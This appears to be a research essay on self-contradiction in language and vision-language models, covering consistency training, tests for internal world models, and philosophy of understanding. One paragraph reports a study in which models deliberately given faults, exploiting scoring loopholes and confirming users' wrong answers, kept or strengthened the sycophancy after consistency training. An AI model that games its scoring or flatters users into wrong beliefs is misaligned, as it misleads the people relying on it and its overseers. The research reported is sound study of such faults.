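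In *Be Consistent! Enhancing Robust Visual Reasoning in LVLMs with Consistency Constraints*, Jing, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained two small vision-language models in this way. GPT-4.1 wrote pairs of linked questions about 5,000 photographs. In one pair, one question is whether a batter has hit the ball, and the other is whether the ball is flying toward or away from the batter. During training, a model earned 1 point for a correct answer and 0.5 for an answer consistent with its reply to the paired question.

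Their test counts a pair as consistent if both answers are right or both are wrong. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

| Version | Consistent pairs | Both answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.9% | 33.2% |
| Full training | 69.3% | 64.4% |
| No reward for correct answers | 67.1% | 61.7% |
| Smaller reward for consistency (0.3) | 67.4% | 60.3% |
| Different training questions | 49.9% | 41.7% |

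Rewarding consistency alone worked almost as well as the full method, even though it gave the model no information about which answers were right. Before training, both answers were already right in about 79% of the model's consistent pairs (33.2 out of 41.9), so the reward mostly reinforced correct answers, which may explain the result. On questions the model usually gets wrong, the same reward could reinforce its mistakes.

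Higher accuracy may explain the final level of consistency. The model's accuracy on single questions, inferred from the figures, was 62% before training and 80% afterward. If errors were independent and the two questions in each pair equally hard, 53% of pairs would be consistent before training and 68% afterward. The trained model was consistent on 69.3% of pairs, slightly more than predicted. Before training, its consistency was 11 points below the prediction, perhaps because one question in each pair was much harder than the other.

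The comparisons also don't show how much the consistency reward contributed, because Jing and colleagues reduced it from 0.5 to 0.3 but never removed it. Changing the training questions had a much larger effect, so practice on this type of question may have mattered more than the reward.

In *Enforcing Logical Invariance in Large Language Models via Symmetry Pair Training*, Yadla instead trains a model to represent logically equivalent prompts similarly inside the network. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this training cut the contradiction rates of Llama-3 8B and Mistral-7B by 19 to 20 points without reducing overall accuracy. Equivalent prompts are an easy case because their answers only have to match.

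Training models to give consistent answers can also reinforce their faults. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied seven training methods to 108 models they had deliberately given faults. The methods encouraged agreement between repeated answers to a prompt or answers to different framings of it, not between answers to related questions. They generally made models less likely to exploit loopholes in how their work was scored. But they more often increased than reduced the models' tendency to confirm users' wrong answers, which fell in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training tends to suppress unstable faults and reinforce stable ones.

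### Whether the gains carry over

Training may help with new facts without helping with new kinds of question. In *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025) train models on a set of facts and rules, with a penalty that grows as a model's answers become more likely to break a rule. Suppose the rule is that if spaniels are dogs, they are mammals, and a model gives a 90% probability that spaniels are dogs and 60% that they are mammals. If the two answers are independent, the chance of accepting the first and rejecting the second, which breaks the rule, is 0.9 × 0.4, or 36%. The rule has a 64% probability of holding, so the penalty is −ln 0.64, or about 0.45.

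Training can lower this penalty by raising the model's confidence that spaniels are mammals or by lowering its confidence that they are dogs. Either change makes the answers more consistent, so the model also needs facts to steer it toward the correct change.

Calanzone and colleagues found that the benefits extended to unseen facts similar to those in training. An earlier version of the work, *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024), tested the models on things absent from training. When training included only 5% to 10% of the available facts, the rule-based method gave more consistent and accurate answers about unseen consequences than ordinary fine-tuning did. With 75% of the facts, ordinary fine-tuning could learn the consequences directly from the training data. A fair test of transfer must therefore exclude the consequences from that data.

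Jing and colleagues also report gains on two image benchmarks that don't measure consistency. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy rose from 64.4% to 80.2% on one, and its score rose from 64.3% to 69.8% on the other. People checked the pairs in their own consistency test, but the procedure for writing them was similar to the one used for the training pairs, so the gains on that test may not carry over to questions written differently. In 2019, Ribeiro and colleagues found that systems trained on rule-generated questions improved much less on questions written by people.

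*CC-LEARN* (Ye, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested a related idea by rewarding a small model for solving groups of six questions that need the same reasoning but concern different subjects. On a set of hard science questions, the share of groups with at least four correct answers rose from 19.0% to 29.8%. Rewarding each correct answer separately raised it to 29.2%, so most of the gain didn't depend on the group reward. Because the questions in a group concern different subjects, their answers can't contradict each other as answers about one chart can.

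Pres and colleagues hope that training on some kinds of consistency will generalize to others, much as training on some instructions teaches a model to follow new ones, but they don't test this. The forecasting results from 2023 give some reason for doubt. A prompt that largely fixed one kind of inconsistency in GPT-4 didn't help with two others, though that experiment changed only the prompt and didn't train the model.

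## What do the contradictions show about understanding?

A model that contradicts itself about a bar chart may seem not to understand the chart. That conclusion follows if someone who understands a thing has one connected picture of it, and if someone with such a picture gives compatible answers to questions about it. Incompatible answers would then show that the model lacks the picture, and therefore the understanding.

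For example, a person looking at the chart of products A, B and C sees where A's bar ends on the scale and that B's bar is taller. The reading and the comparison come from the same picture, so they agree. A model that reads 40 for A and 55 for B but answers that A sold more seems to have produced each answer separately.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but both premises are open to challenge. A model might have a connected picture but fail to use it, and people might understand things without one.

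### Connected pictures and surface patterns

Many philosophers think of understanding as seeing how things connect, and *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) starts from this idea. On this view, a person who understands a subject can, for example, handle new situations and work out what would happen if something were different, not just recite facts. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) similarly traces human understanding to internal models of things and their causes. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a language model may lack understanding on such accounts if it has no satisfactory model of the world.

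Some researchers argue that language models have only learned which words tend to go together. Mitchell and Krakauer, who present both sides of the debate, give the example of BERT, an early model. In one test, BERT was given an argument that felons should be allowed to vote because someone who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. It had to choose which statement fitted the argument, "Grand theft auto is a felony" or "Grand theft auto is not a felony". BERT did almost as well as people on such questions. Then a research group noticed that words like "not" helped to predict the right answer. When the group changed the questions so that these clues no longer worked, BERT did about as well as guessing.

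A model that relies on such clues is likely to contradict itself, because a clue that leads to the right answer to one question may be missing from a related question or suggest the wrong answer to it. Similarly, Mancoridis and colleagues interpret the results of their concept tests as evidence that models represent the same concept in conflicting ways.

Experts have disagreed about whether language models can understand language at all. Mitchell and Krakauer cite a 2022 survey that asked 480 language researchers whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some nontrivial sense. Of those surveyed, 51% said yes and 49% said no. The survey predates current models, but better models don't settle the part of the disagreement that was about what understanding means.

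Mitchell and Krakauer also warn that tests designed for people may not work on models, because a large model can exploit patterns that no person would notice. Failures call for the same caution, since a mistake that would reveal ignorance in a person may have another cause in a model.

### Knowing something and showing it

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) borrows from linguistics the distinction between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when it has to show that knowledge. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. But they stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface, so they may drop toys only because they can't control their hands well.

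If a model's contradictions are like these slips, it may still have a connected picture. But any failure could be explained away like this, so Firestone recommends experiments that remove the suspected obstacle. For instance, chimpanzees can't produce English sounds, so researchers taught a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky sign language. Nim learned some words but never the grammar, which suggests that the vocal tract wasn't the only obstacle.

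The same approach can make comparisons between people and machines fairer. Some image-recognition programs labeled meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. People would normally never do this, but the programs had to choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels, their choices matched the programs' more often than chance would predict.

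Comparisons of consistency between models and people can be similarly unfair. A model can't see its earlier answers when each question is a separate query, whereas a person usually remembers them. In the 2019 study by Ribeiro and colleagues, people could see the original question and answer while they answered the implied questions. A fairer test would ask people related questions weeks apart and require immediate answers.

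Researchers can also remove an obstacle by letting the model reason before it answers. In Greenblatt's tests, reasoning first let Claude Opus 4.5 combine facts that it often failed to combine when it had to answer immediately.

Firestone's example of a failure that no such obstacle explains is judging "same" and "different". Nine image-recognition networks could learn to tell whether two shapes were touching, but they did little or no better than guessing at whether two shapes were the same. People given the same two answers to choose from find this trivial. Firestone takes this as a sign of a deep difference between those networks and people. The vision-language models that Wu and Latecki tested also had trouble with "same" and "different", but most of them could compare their own descriptions once the photograph was removed, so those models weren't missing the ability to compare.

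The distinction is harder to apply to models than to babies. A baby's weak control of its hands is clearly separate from its knowledge of gravity. But a model's preference for answering "different" is stored in the same weights as everything it has learned about color, so it is unclear whether the preference hides the model's understanding of sameness or is part of it.

### Degrees and kinds of understanding

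Beckmann and Queloz reject the idea that a model either understands or doesn't. They distinguish three kinds of understanding, each of which builds on the one before:

- Conceptual understanding means recognizing the same thing under different descriptions. Researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When they greatly amplified it, the model claimed to be the bridge.
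- State-of-the-world understanding means connecting concepts into facts and keeping track of changes.
- Principled understanding means replacing many memorized facts with a rule that explains them all.

Their main example of tracking changes is Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. A move can flip many of the opponent's discs, so the color of the disc on a square depends on much of the game so far. Probes could read the contents of all 64 squares from the model's internal states almost perfectly. When researchers altered those states to change the color of a disc, the model chose moves that were legal only on the altered board. It was therefore using an internal picture of the board to choose its moves.

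Beckmann and Queloz discuss the objection to this kind of evidence that a program could detect jet streams in the numbers of a climate simulation, but nobody would say that the simulation understands jet streams. They reply that Othello-GPT represents the board in a simple form and that changing this representation changes the model's moves in the expected way. This is good evidence that the model has a picture of the board. Whether having one amounts to understanding depends on the definition of understanding.

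The same research shows how a model can have a connected picture of something and still contradict itself. Near the end of a game, Othello-GPT seemed to rely less on its representation of the board. The researchers suspected that it switched to simpler rules of thumb because few moves were left. A language model might likewise answer one question from a connected picture and a related question from a shortcut. The contradiction would show that the two answers didn't come from the same picture, but the model could still have one. However, Othello is a small, closed world, and Beckmann and Queloz caution against assuming that models can track the real world as well.

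Mitchell and Krakauer suggest that AI may have produced new kinds of understanding. Models that draw on huge numbers of statistical patterns would be better at problems that require a great deal of recorded knowledge, while people would be better at problems where data are scarce and causes matter more. If so, contradictions may be a normal weakness of a different kind of understanding. But this idea needs independent evidence, because otherwise people could use it to excuse any failure.

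### Testing for a map of Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) took another approach in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, testing directly whether models have a connected picture of a subject. The subjects they used, such as street maps and board games, have a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them.

They first show why a high share of correct answers isn't enough. In their version of Connect Four, players drop disks into any of seven columns with space left until the board is full. If the columns are 1,000 rows high, a program that chooses columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, although it keeps no record of the board.

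Their test therefore looks at longer continuations. Suppose two taxi routes reach the same corner of Manhattan on the way to the same destination. The streets ahead are the same, however the taxi got there. Let L(s) be the set of continuations that a model allows after route s. If routes s₁ and s₂ lead to the same corner and have the same destination, a model with a coherent map should satisfy

L(s₁) = L(s₂)

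Vafa and colleagues call this compression, because the model has to treat many routes as one position. They also test distinction. If two routes lead to different positions, the model should identify the continuations that are legal after one route but not the other.

The researchers trained small models from scratch on directions for trips between real taxi pickup and drop-off points. One model learned from the shortest routes, one from routes that were shortest under varying conditions, and one from random walks through the streets. The table shows each model's results. The last three columns show how often a model completed a valid route when the researchers randomly replaced some of its turns with other legal ones.

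| Training routes | Next turn legal | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes, no detours | 1% of turns replaced | 10% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | almost 100% | 10% | 20% | 99% | 69% | 8% |
| Shortest, varying conditions | almost 100% | 5% | 24% | 96% | 52% | 3% |
| Random walks | almost 100% | 50% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 100% |

Without detours, the model trained on the shortest routes produced the shortest possible route 97% of the time. But it usually allowed different continuations from the same position, and when each turn had a 1% chance of a detour, the share of valid routes fell by 30 percentage points. Its training sequences averaged about 40 tokens, and detours at that rate would affect roughly a third of routes of that length. This suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make the model fail.

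A pair of routes fails the compression test if the model allows even one continuation after the first route that it doesn't allow after the second. Rare errors could therefore produce a low compression score, just as one wrong answer can make a whole question set inconsistent.

Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the street map implied by the random-walk model's routes to check whether its errors were only occasional mistakes. The map contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. They then added random errors to correct routes, at the same rate as the model's own errors, and the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so the model's errors were not just occasional departures from a correct map.

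Yet 97% of the random-walk model's routes were valid even when half of its turns were replaced at random. A model can thus fail half of the compression test and still handle detours well. The difference probably comes from the training data, since random walks contain many wrong turns to recover from and the shortest routes contain none.

Vafa and colleagues applied a similar test to eight language models, all from 2024 or earlier, using puzzles about three people in three seats. "A is in seat 1 and B is in seat 2" describes the same arrangement as "B is in seat 2 and C is in seat 3". If a model accepts that C is two seats from A after the first description but rejects it after the second, it contradicts itself. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that fully specified the seating, but its compression score was 21%. Vafa and colleagues write that no model scored above 40%, though their results give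 53% for the largest Qwen 1.5 model. Either way, these models could solve the puzzles without consistently recognizing when two descriptions meant the same thing.

They also tested two versions of Othello-GPT. The version trained on random legal games did well on both compression and distinction, and played almost perfectly after detours. The version trained on championship games did poorly on both and failed as soon as the researchers changed its moves. But Beckmann and Queloz cite the championship version as having the broader grasp of the board, because distant squares influenced its choice of move, as they would an expert's.

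Both findings may be correct. Championship games contain few bad moves, so a model can learn from them what experts tend to play without learning exactly which moves are legal. Such a model will look incoherent when tested on the rules, but may not when tested on strategy. Testing for a world model is more precise than asking in general whether a model understands, but the tester still has to choose which world the model should have learned.

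### How connected are people's pictures?

People also hold beliefs that can't all be true. The philosopher David Lewis wrote in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982) that he used to believe that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. As with the bar chart, any two of these beliefs could be true together, but not all three.

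Lewis's explanation was that the beliefs were in separate fragments, which guided behavior in different situations and were never all used at once. Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, describes the general pattern as having information that is available for some purposes but not for others. For example, someone might drive a familiar route easily but draw it wrongly on a map.

This idea applies whether or not a model has beliefs. In *The Fragmentation of Belief*, Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021) invite readers who dislike the word "belief" to replace it with "information". If a mind processes stored information, we can ask how that storage is organized, and we can ask the same question about a language model.

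Fragmentation appears in beliefs about vision as well as street directions. In *Fragmented and conflicted*, Fischer, Allen and Engelhardt (2023) asked people without philosophical training how far they agreed with statements and pictures about how vision works. Many participants accepted the view that philosophers often attribute to ordinary people, that we see objects directly. But they also accepted a conflicting view, and few held consistently to the direct one.

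People also overestimate how much they understand, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. Rozenblit and Keil demonstrated it in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes their procedure. Participants rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers, on a scale from 1 to 7, then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them work. They then answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again.

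Participants rated their understanding higher before explaining than afterward. They overestimated it more for mechanisms than for movie plots, facts such as capital cities, or procedures such as cooking pasta. They had apparently mistaken a general idea of what a zipper does for knowledge of how it works.

The drop in ratings may partly reflect a general loss of confidence from trying to explain something, as well as the gaps people discover in a particular explanation. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that people who had tried to explain a zipper also reported knowing less about how snow forms. The illusion does show that people can feel they understand familiar things without being able to say how the parts connect. But it is about how people rate themselves, so it isn't direct evidence that their answers contradict each other.

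Comparisons between people and models often overestimate people. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the term "anthropofabulation" for judging machines against an inflated idea of human ability. The test by Gu and colleagues on eggs and flashlights shows how this can happen. They suggest in their introduction that people have coherent pictures of everyday things, but they did not ask people the thousands of separate questions they asked the models.

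### Whether human errors are different

Mancoridis and colleagues could accept that people are often wrong and still defend their conclusion, because it depends on how people go wrong, not how often. They think human misunderstandings follow a few predictable patterns that models' errors may not share.

The illusion of explanatory depth partly supports this argument. People overrate their understanding, and the gaps show when they try to explain. The models in the potemkin study failed in the opposite way, by explaining a concept correctly and then misusing it. However, Rozenblit and Keil studied mechanisms rather than concepts like rhyme, so their results don't show whether people would make the models' mistakes.

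Each of Lewis's fragments was coherent, and the same situation should activate the same fragment. A model with such fragments would give one stable answer when asked about the street and another when asked about the railroad, and the conflict would appear only when someone compared them. If its answer to a single question changes from one conversation to the next, random variation is a better explanation than fragmentation.

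People can correct contradictory beliefs when they see them side by side. Similarly, GPT-5.4 stopped contradicting itself about the legal deadlines when it answered all the questions together, but its verdicts were no more accurate.

### What different patterns of error would show

Errors that all follow from the same mistake are evidence that a model connects its answers. For example, a model that reads A's sales as 60 instead of 40 should give the total for the three products as 145 instead of 125. If it gives exactly 145 in a separate query, that is unlikely to be chance. Testers can look for these specific wrong answers, and can also check whether the model gets every question in a set right more often than it would if its errors were independent. But if the chart is attached to every query, the model may misread A's bar the same way each time. Matching errors would then show that it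 combines its readings correctly, but not that it keeps a lasting representation of the chart.

Errors that look independent, as GPT-4.1's nearly do on ConsistencyBench, are harder to interpret. They might mean that the model works out each answer separately, or that it has a good picture of the subject but slips at random when it answers. If the most common answers over many repetitions still contradict each other, random slips are probably not the whole explanation. A tester could also adapt the check that Vafa and colleagues used for the street map, by adding random errors to a correct set of answers at the model's own error rate and seeing whether the resulting contradictions resemble the model's.

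If errors vanish when a model can write out its reasoning, it had the necessary information and could combine it, so the contradiction came from the test conditions. That supports Firestone's view over the view that the model has learned only surface patterns. But the model may have formed a connected picture only while writing, as a person does when solving a problem on paper.

A model that reasons from one stable picture of a subject should give consistent answers across separate conversations, while a model that builds a new picture each time may be coherent within each conversation and still contradict itself between them. Subramaniam's results on explanations fit the second possibility, since step-by-step reasoning increased contradictions when more than one explanation was plausible.
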